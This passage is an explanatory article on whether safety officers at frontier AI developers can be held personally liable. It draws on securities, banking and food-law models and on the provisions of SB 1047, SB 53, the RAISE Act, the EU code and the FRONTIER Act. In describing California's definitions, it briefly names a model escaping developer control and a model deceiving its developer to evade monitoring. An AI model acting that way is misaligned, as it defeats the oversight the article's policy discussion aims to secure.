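# Personal liability for named safety officers at AI developers

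## What it means to hold a safety officer personally liable

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish plans for keeping those models from causing mass harm, and some appoint a senior employee to carry out the plans. Personal liability means that a regulator or a court can punish that employee individually, with a fine, a ban from office or prison, when the company misstates its safety work or fails to do it. *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers (Fontenot, Broder et al., 2026), states that under US law officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they took a direct part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise. Lawmakers have made wider exceptions for banking, company accounts, and food and drugs, and anyone drafting such a rule for AI would probably start from those.

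### Developers, frameworks and officers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, which legislators mostly define by computing power. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists a lower computing threshold for the European Union, 10^25 operations.

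In its safety framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A large developer's framework must state the capability thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk, the safeguards that follow, and how the company reviews both before it releases a model or uses it widely in-house. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of model weights (the trained parameters,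 which a thief could copy), risks from internal use, and the response to critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of weights or a loss of control if someone is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, even if no one is hurt, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Companies were writing such documents before any law required it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Naver and Amazon. The policies consist mostly of conditional promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company undertakes to maintain filters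 on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions from them, and security measures. The policy also lists more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone. The difference in wording matters for liability because failing to follow a recommendation is not a breach.

The same policy gives the clearest short description of what a safety officer does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated staff member who approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and ensures that the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of noncompliance, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets it when the text is unclear. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the post to the first version of the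 policy and adds that company frameworks like this one became a foundation for the California, New York and EU laws. However, Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says that the company meets statutory requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents. The officer in charge of a company's own policy could therefore be someone other than the person who would answer for the statutory framework.

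### Naming, signing and punishing

Three arrangements tend to run together in debate, and they have quite different consequences.

Naming an officer lets staff, and perhaps a regulator, know who is responsible for the framework. This can change a good deal inside a company, because the officer now has to be present when the company decides on a release, but naming alone does not expose the officer to a penalty.

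Requiring the officer to sign makes them personally vouch that a report is accurate or that the company has complied with a rule. The officer cannot easily say later that the report was someone else's work. An untrue claim leads to a penalty only if another rule imposes one.

Punishing the officer requires a further rule that settles what the person must have done or known, who must prove it, and what the sanction is. Such a rule need not depend on a signature or a formal designation. British law can punish a bank's senior manager for a failure in the manager's own area even if the manager never vouched for anything in writing, and an American food executive can be convicted because of the authority that came with the job. But a developer can name a safety officer and publish the duties on its website without exposing that officer to any new penalty.

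### The four routes to an individual

Fault standards are listed here from most to least demanding. Intent means that the person meant to deceive or knew that a statement was untrue. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious chance of being wrong. Negligence requires no bad state of mind, only conduct that falls short of what a reasonable person in that position would have done. Under strict liability, the person's state of mind is irrelevant. The burden of proof also varies. A regulator in a civil case generally has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

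| Route | Existing model | Fault standard | Burden of proof | Usual sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of one's own | US securities fraud | Intent or recklessness; negligence under some provisions | Regulator or prosecutor | Fine, ban from office; prison in criminal cases |
| No reasonable steps in an assigned area | British banking | Negligence | Regulator | Fine, suspension, ban |
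| Untrue certification | US company accounts | Knowledge that the report falls short | Prosecutor | Fine, prison |
| Holding the post | US food and drug law | None, given the power to prevent the offence | Prosecutor, once the defendant has had the chance to raise powerlessness | Fine, up to a year in prison |

To distinguish these, suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The developer then releases one model without that test.

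If the safety officer falsely told investors that the test had taken place, the case depends on what the officer knew. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove scienter, an intent to deceive, when it seeks an injunction under the main antifraud provisions. Lower courts also accept recklessness about the truth. But the Court exempted sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, under which a careless misstatement can be enough. The sanctions also depend on scienter. Under federal law, a court may bar a person from serving as an officer or director of a public company for violating section 17(a)(1), which requires scienter, if the conduct shows unfitness to serve. A prosecutor who proves that the officer knowingly carried out a scheme to defraud investors can ask for up to 25 years in prison.

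California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A materially false assurance that was sincere but unreasonable would therefore break the rule, so the standard is lower than scienter. However, the ban and the penalty apply to the developer, not to individual officers.

**A failure to take reasonable steps.** Suppose instead that the officer said nothing false but never checked whether the test had happened. The closest model is section 66A of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Financial Conduct Authority must show that the person was a senior manager of the firm, that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, and that the manager was responsible for the activities in which the breach occurred. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps that a person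 in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach or stop it continuing. It does not have to show that the manager knew about the breach. Another part of the section covers people who were knowingly concerned in one.

The burden of proof for the last element has changed. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as it stood in March 2016, the manager had to satisfy the regulator that he or she had taken reasonable steps. Parliament has since put that burden on the regulator, and an older case suggests how much this can matter. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, fined John Pottage, the chief executive of UBS's British wealth management business, £100,000. The Law Gazette's *Financial services* reports the allegation that he assessed the business poorly when he arrived and monitored it too loosely to see how soon its serious flaws called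 for a systematic overhaul. Pottage referred the decision to a tribunal. The flaws were real, but according to a briefing on Citibank's website, the authority did not satisfy the judges that his conduct was unreasonable, and they thought the steps he took were reasonable.

**An untrue certification.** Suppose that the officer signed a statement that the company had complied with its framework. The American template is a criminal provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in writing that each periodic financial report fully complies with the securities rules and "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's finances and results. An executive who signs knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the executive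 does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

Those are the heaviest penalties for any signature discussed here, but the prosecution must meet a demanding fault standard. An officer who signs a wrong report but honestly believes it is correct commits no offence under this section. A legislator copying the model for AI would have to decide whether to keep that limit or also punish a signer who should have checked the report and did not.

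**Holding the post.** In the last version of the story, the officer said nothing, signed nothing and did not know the test was missing. US food and drug law still allows a conviction. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over insanitary conditions in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors establish a basic case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not show that he was aware of wrongdoing. A defendant who claims he was "powerless" to prevent the violation must offer some evidence of this. The government must then still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power, along with the other elements of his guilt. The president, John Park, paid a $50 fine on each count. The basic maximum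 penalty is still a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both.

Lawyers disagree about whether this is liability without fault. The justices thought that a "responsible share" in a violation implied some blame, and they denied that rank alone was enough to convict. *The Crime of Doing Nothing* (2007), by defence lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, instead describes the offence as "being in the wrong position at the wrong time" and, in effect, strict liability for the acts of others. A safety officer's liability would depend largely on the post's actual powers. An officer who must approve each release has the sort of authority that Park had, but one who could only advise and was overruled by the chief executive could fairly claim to have been powerless.

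### Why punish a person as well as the company

A company pays its fines with money that belongs to its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. The fines can also be small relative to revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 1943, when it first upheld the conviction of a drug company's president. It cited Congress's wish that businesses not see criminal penalties as a "license fee" for illegitimate trade. According to *Criminal Liability Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, when the Food and Drug Administration recommends a criminal case against a company, its policy is to include at least one officer or employee as a defendant, on the theory that criminal sanctions deter poorly unless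 they fall on people.

Shareholders may end up paying even a personal fine if the company has promised its officer indemnification, meaning that it will cover legal costs and sometimes penalties. The officer cannot pass on a ban from office or a prison sentence.

The second reason is that responsibility in a large firm can spread until nobody holds it. At Anthropic the safety officer approves relevant releases, but the chief executive and the officer together propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, a separate trust is consulted, and outside reviewers comment on the risk reports. Each of these checks is sensible, but after a failure each participant could say with some justice that the decision belonged to somebody else. Samuel, a writer on financial compliance, recalls British commentators in the 1990s making a similar complaint that financial firms paid fines for appalling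 behaviour while their senior managers escaped public blame. He adds that regulators did sometimes act against individuals, or had firms quietly retire them. The reasonable-steps rule addresses the problem by tying liability to a manager's area of responsibility, so that the argument about who is in charge can take place before anything goes wrong.

### Two predictions

Supporters of personal liability expect it to produce more diligence and fuller disclosure. An officer who could be fined or lose a career will ask to see the test results before vouching for them, and will press for more staff and time. If a published claim turns out to be wrong, the officer has a reason to correct it early. Colleagues who want to skip a step will find it harder to overrule someone who can point to a legal duty.

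Critics expect personal liability to make the officer put effort into minutes and sign-offs that would look good to an investigator, whether or not they make a model safer. They also expect public statements to get vaguer and frameworks to promise less, since a vague promise is hard to break. Able candidates, they predict, will turn the job down or ask for more money and protection, and some current officers will leave.

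The two accounts differ on how specific a company's safety claims will be, how soon it will report its own failures, how long officers will stay, and who will replace them. Outsiders can partly observe all of these. Paperwork is a poorer guide because, under a reasonable-steps rule, careful officers and merely defensive ones both have good reason to keep extensive records. More documents after a change in the law would therefore fit either prediction.

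## Named officers in frontier AI laws and bills

Frontier AI bills have included clauses about responsible officers since early 2024, but legislators weakened or removed several of them before the bills became law. One version of California's first bill would have required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The laws that California and New York later passed punish only the company, and New York dropped a duty to designate senior compliance staff before its law took effect. Prison terms for individuals have since reappeared in the US Congress, but the FRONTIER Act, a detailed federal bill from July 2026, would impose them only on people who defy a government emergency order.

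### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a "safety and security protocol", an earlier name for a safety framework, and to certify every year that they had complied with the bill. According to an early summary by the California Legislature, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign the certification. That summary does not mention perjury in connection with the signature. By April 16, the summary opening the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) referred to "an annual certification under penalty of perjury", which the company would send to a new state office.

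The April draft required a second sworn document. A developer would be exempt from most of the duties if it could reasonably rule out that a planned model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. It had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the ordinary requirements.

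Perjury carries two to four years' imprisonment in California, and opponents of the bill emphasized this penalty. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury either. He was right about the law, because a California prosecutor has to show that the defendant willfully stated something as true while knowing that it was false. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

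The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, objected more carefully in its reply to Wiener. It accepted that perjury has to be willful, but pointed out that the officer would be swearing to estimates of the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. An officer would have to decide which risks to list and how to describe them, and might be charged for leaving out a remote disaster. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise companies to include "a litany of risks to avoid legal exposure", which would make the document less informative. It cited Joost Impink and colleagues (2021), who found that above a certain level, more financial disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts.

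The forecast of convictions is weak, because an officer who leaves out a risk they honestly think negligible has not knowingly lied. The forecast about padding is harder to dismiss, because lawyers respond to the chance of an investigation as well as a conviction, and extra warnings have almost no downside for a company. However, the Impink study concerns the volume of financial disclosures and does not show that a perjury clause would lead to more padding than a civil penalty would.

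Anthropic also wanted the perjury clause removed. In a July 2024 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) listed this among minor changes and called criminal penalties and terms like perjury "not essential to achieving the primary objectives of the legislation." It mainly objected to letting the state sue companies over their safety practices before any harm had occurred, because it thought the field was too young. Its own policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product launch. It accepted state penalties for companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, or that made materially false statements about one.

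Wiener accepted a good part of this in August. Calvin, who worked for a co-sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sets out the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The certifications became "statements of compliance", which companies would submit to the state attorney general, and the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". California's existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply instead. Brookings thought the change might make little difference because perjury convictions are rare. It noted concern that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the charge, but thought intentional lies about a safety protocol might warrant criminal liability because the possible harms were so large.

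Another August amendment, which probably mattered more, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer had signed a false statement of compliance and nobody was yet in danger, the company would not have faced the bill's main fines, and the state would have had to rely on the general law about false filings.

### What the final text expected of officers

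The version the California Legislature passed in late August 2024 still covered officers in more detail than the state laws that followed it. It required developers to implement their protocols as written, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" among employees and contractors. A company could divide this job among several managers, and no clause expressly required it to publish their names.

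The chief technology officer or a more senior officer, who could be someone other than the named officer, had to sign a statement of compliance every year and another within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public use. The statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance: the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and the contact details of any outsiders who helped validate it.

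The most useful part of the SB 1047 clause is the requirement that would have put the executive's checks on file with the attorney general from the start. An executive who signs a bare declaration can later claim to have relied on subordinates, and an investigator then has to reconstruct what the executive knew. Under SB 1047, the investigator would have had a record of the checks and could have asked the outside testers whether they had done the work. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or lie. But the requirement also encourages the record-keeping that critics of personal liability complain about, because a long list of reviewed materials makes an officer look diligent whether or not anyone read them closely.

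From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer once a year. The auditor's report would have had to cover internal controls, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. If a legislature ever added personal liability on the model of *Park*, either side could use the auditor's findings on empowerment as evidence of the officer's real powers. The company would also have had to publish the report, with redactions, so outsiders might have learned if its safety officer had little authority.

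The bill would also have barred developers from punishing employees, including corporate officers, for telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about breaches of its safety duties or any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety officer overruled by the chief executive could have taken such a concern to the state under this protection.

None of these clauses penalized the designated managers or the signing officer. The duties fell on the developer, which faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

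Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He did not comment on the designation or signature clauses, and he wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable." The veto is therefore poor evidence that he opposed making executives answer for safety.

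### What became law in three states

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It left out the officer clauses. A large developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The company may mention its safety officer there, but no executive has to sign the framework or a statement of compliance.

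The law relies instead on the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which bans materially false statements by the company. A parallel rule covers large developers' statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Legislators softened the ban late in the process with amendments that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to the present $1 million.

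A company that relies on this exception will need to show that its statement was reasonable at the time, and the evidence will often be the safety officer's test reports and emails. The officer risks no fine under SB 53, but may have to explain their work in a case against their employer.

New York at first went further than California, then scaled back its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act required a safety and security protocol that, among other things, designated senior compliance personnel. The amended act replaces the protocol with a framework modeled on California's. Cooley lists risk thresholds, safeguards, outside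 evaluations, cybersecurity, incidents and internal governance among the things the framework must describe, but not the designation of senior staff.

New York's closest remaining requirement to naming a safety officer is a designated point of contact. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the regulator, listing its names, New York addresses, certain owners and points of contact, and renew it at least every two years. The requirement does not amount to naming a safety officer, because the person who handles the regulator's questions could be a junior lawyer with no say over model releases.

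The amendment also removed the annual audit, the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section that protected employees, including corporate officers, who reported safety concerns. Safety officers in New York therefore lost both a formal mandate and a dedicated protection. California's law still protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Cooley attributes most of the changes to alignment with California and mentions no particular objection to designating senior staff. The clause on designating senior staff seems to have been removed mainly because California had no equivalent.

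The maximum penalties in New York fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department already requires the financial firms it regulates to file signed cybersecurity certifications. The office might try to require something similar from AI developers, although a developer could argue that a personal signature goes beyond a reporting requirement.

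Illinois took up the audit idea in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires auditors to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", the same wording as SB 1047's audit clause. Such an audit puts less pressure on an individual than a signature does, but it requires an outsider to judge whether the people in charge of safety have real authority, which readers can't tell from a name on a website.

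### Europe divides the job

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers responsibility in more detail than the enacted American laws. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for what American laws call catastrophic risk. Signatories commit to defining clear responsibilities for these risks at all levels of the company.

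The code divides the work of managing risk into four roles and describes one way of filling them that counts as compliance. Under this arrangement, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research and product development own the risks that their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the research or product business. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the whole arrangement works.

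Unlike the American idea of a responsible officer, the EU arrangement makes the head of research responsible for the risks that come out of the research. A company that names a single safety officer can give the impression that safety is that person's problem, while the head of research goes on setting the release schedule. The EU code also commits companies to giving the people it makes responsible for risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, so that their responsibility is more than nominal.

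The code does not require the executives to sign anything or set any penalty for them. If a company fails to comply with the AI Act itself, the Commission can fine the model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the code settles in advance which executive is in charge of what, the companies that signed it would already have done much of the groundwork if European legislators later wanted a reasonable-steps rule.

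### Proposals to name an officer

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline from 2025, has some of the clearest wording about a single officer. It would require each large developer, including Anthropic, to identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out its safety framework and complying with it. Because the safety framework would be public, the officer's name, or at least their title, presumably would be too. The company would have to certify its compliance, but the outline does not require the officer to sign the certification.

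Anthropic proposed a ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, with civil penalties for material violations and a 30-day right to cure (correct) a violation. The outline mentions no penalty for the officer. It also leaves open whether the right to cure covers deliberate lies. If it does, the threat of a penalty would do little to deter false statements that no one outside the company had noticed. The proposal would have placed little new burden on Anthropic, which already had a Responsible Scaling Officer.

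In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar suggestion in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Every covered developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework, to "help provide direct accountability". The group does not explain how the accountability would work. The penalties it describes are for developers that fail to meet federal standards, make knowingly false statements or fail to keep required records.

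ARI's plan might nevertheless put more pressure on the officer than Anthropic's, because government examiners would inspect each developer's safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. The examiners would presumably deal with the named officer more than with anyone else. ARI's plan would also protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith, and it would bar penalties based only on a truthful disclosure. Those protections address the fear that officers would write vaguer reports to stay out of trouble. If Congress ever extended penalties to the officer, it would make sense to extend the protections too.

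### Whom the FRONTIER Act could send to prison

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that Congress has not enacted. The July 22, 2026 text repeats the audit language of SB 1047 almost word for word. An annual auditor would assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation" of its framework. SB 1047 also separately required developers to designate such people, but the FRONTIER Act does not. A developer that had put nobody in charge would get a critical audit report, but it is not clear that it would have broken any rule unless its own framework had promised an appointment.

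The bill would require companies to give the Commerce Department the names of three points of contact, the first of whom would be responsible for receiving inquiries. This is an administrative job, as in New York. No one at the developer would have to sign a statement of compliance. The required signatures would come from the outside lead auditor and, for the very largest developers, from the lead partner of a licensed verification organisation. That partner would certify at least twice a year that the organisation's report was accurate and left out nothing material. The verification organisation would be immune from most lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe.

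Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per ordinary violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. These penalties apply to failing to publish a framework or comply with it, and to knowingly making an inaccurate statement in the report that accompanies a new model. A large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement, or puts false information in one, pays $10,000 a day.

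The criminal provision is in a different part of the bill, on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with possible renewal. Anyone who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of" an order could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

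Criminal liability for willfully violating an order to suspend a model applies to individuals regardless of their title. A chief executive who told engineers to keep the model running would be an obvious target for prosecution, and an engineer who knew of the order and carried on might be too. A safety officer would be at risk only if they took part in the violation. "Willfully" in American criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. That is hard to prove, but a written order served on the company would make it much easier. Prosecutors would not need to show that the company's safety work was inadequate.

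The civil penalties for breaching an order could also reach individuals. The order binds the developer, its affiliates, and "any other person" who has actual notice of it and acts together with them in the restricted activity. Anyone bound by the order who violates it faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily, and the bill does not require this violation to be willful. An employee could therefore, in theory, owe up to $10 million for one day's violation, though a court might read "any other person" more narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by stating whether the phrase covers employees or only other companies.

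The bill also prevents a defendant from challenging the validity of a final order in an enforcement action. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one has followed, except on constitutional claims. The developer can ask the Secretary for a quick hearing and later sue in Washington, D.C. In the meantime, an officer who believed the order was unlawful would have to obey it or risk prosecution. That is severe, but an emergency order would be of little use if each executive could decide whether it was valid.

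Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a harsher federal bill, with prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state rule that made companies publish the name of their safety officer would probably count as risk disclosure. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. Because the bill defines a developer as an entity, a state might try to avoid the ban by placing a duty on the officer personally, but a court could easily treat that as an evasion. ARI's blueprint would instead leave states free to pass laws stricter than the federal minimum.

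### The skipped test under each text

The table compares what the main texts would do to an individual.

| Text and status | Is an officer named? | Must an officer sign? | Can an individual be punished, and for what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Company designates senior personnel | Yes, the chief technology officer or someone more senior | Perjury in the April draft; removed in August |
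| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | No | No, company only |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Points of contact only, according to Cooley | Cooley reports no such duty | Cooley reports penalties for developers only |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Company assigns roles to board and executives | No | No, the AI Act's fines fall on the provider |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Yes, one corporate officer | No, the company certifies | None stated |
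| ARI's 2026 blueprint | Yes, one officer | None stated | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Points of contact; auditors assess senior personnel | Only outside auditors and verifiers | Yes, for violating an emergency order |

The developer in the earlier example promised that outsiders would test whether its models could help with biological weapons, then released a model without that test. In California today, SB 53 would penalise only the company, even if the safety officer had drafted a public statement that the test had taken place, knowing this was false. Prosecutors would have to use general fraud law to hold the officer liable.

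Under the April 2024 draft of SB 1047, an executive who swore that the company had complied, knowing that it had not, could have been charged with perjury, but one who honestly but carelessly believed that the test had happened would not have committed that crime. Under the final version, neither executive could have been charged with perjury. That version might have revealed a missed test sooner, though, because it required the statement of compliance to describe the testing and give contact details for any outsiders the company relied on.

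Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could owe $1 million for each day the violation continued, and the annual auditor would have to report a material departure from the framework. The safety officer would face no penalty for missing the test. Criminal liability would arise only if the Secretary of Commerce judged the danger imminent and ordered the model withdrawn, and someone then deliberately kept it available.

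## Safety officer posts that AI developers have created

California and New York do not require AI developers to name a safety officer, so each company decides whether to have one and how much power to give the post. Anthropic has gone furthest in giving the post power. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive jointly approve risk assessments and release plans. At OpenAI the chief executive decides after taking advice, Google DeepMind relies on committees, and Meta and xAI have published less about who does this work. These differences affect liability because it is hard to defend punishing someone for a release they had no power to stop.

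### Anthropic's joint decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. Together they "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it.

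Read literally, the policy gives the officer a veto, since both the officer and the chief executive must approve the report, but it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Its governance section also doesn't specify the officer's reporting line, length of service or protection from dismissal. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto depends on the officer's willingness to lose the job. A legislator who wanted to make the officer liable could reduce this risk by requiring the board to approve any dismissal.

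After approving a report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Directors receive quarterly updates on staff reports of noncompliance, and at least one director can receive complaints about the officer's own conduct. But the officer reports to the board jointly with the chief executive, and the policy does not guarantee a private meeting with the directors, which an overruled officer would badly need.

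The officer can do one useful thing alone, which is to trigger an outside review. Anthropic must commission this review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Only one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust needs to judge that the omissions are that serious.

The policy does not require the officer to sign a statement that a report is accurate. An approval would still be good evidence in a case about reasonable steps, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could testify about what it contained. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. US securities law requires the chief executive, the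 senior finance officers and a majority of directors to sign the registration statement for such a sale, and investors can sue them personally if it is materially misleading. The safety officer does not have to sign unless they also hold one of those positions.

The standard the officer applies has become less definite. In the first version of the policy, as GovAI recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. An officer could have cited that rule and refused to go on. The current policy calls for a reasoned judgment about risks and benefits, which gives the officer more discretion but less to cite in an argument with colleagues. A regulator would also find it harder to prove that anyone had broken the current policy.

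The officer also helps write the rules. According to Anthropic's online history of the policy (2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had failed in several ways to meet the letter of its first policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the safety risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but under personal liability, the officer who answered for the late evaluation would also be one of the two people proposing the looser deadline. The board, which has to approve such changes, would need to examine them more closely if the officer stood to benefit. Anthropic's officer also risked no penalty for the disclosure. If the officer had faced one, a lawyer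 might have recommended disclosing less.

### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's head of preparedness has a more technical job. According to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026), the job description puts the holder in charge of the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework.

Under the April 2025 edition of that framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Before that, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The head of preparedness can therefore produce alarming test results, and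 the group can recommend against a release, but neither can block it.

A rule like the one in *Park* bases liability on the power to prevent a violation, so the head of preparedness would have a strong defence and the chief executive a weak one. A reasonable-steps rule could be fair to the head of preparedness if it covered only what that person controls, such as whether the tests were done competently and whether the advisory group saw the bad results as well as the good. Extending it to the release decision would be unfair.

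OpenAI may also "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. An officer might therefore prepare a model for one set of safeguards and the chief executive might release it with another, without anyone violating the framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's announcement covers incident response, security and reporting, but does not identify the person responsible for any of them.

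The second framework, like Anthropic's separate compliance documents, would complicate a law that punished "the officer responsible for the safety framework", because that officer could easily be a lawyer or compliance manager. Such a person might be the least suitable target, since they would know the filing well but have little say over the model. A statute would work better if it identified the officer by the decisions they control, such as approving a release or reporting an incident.

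### Committees and controlling shareholders

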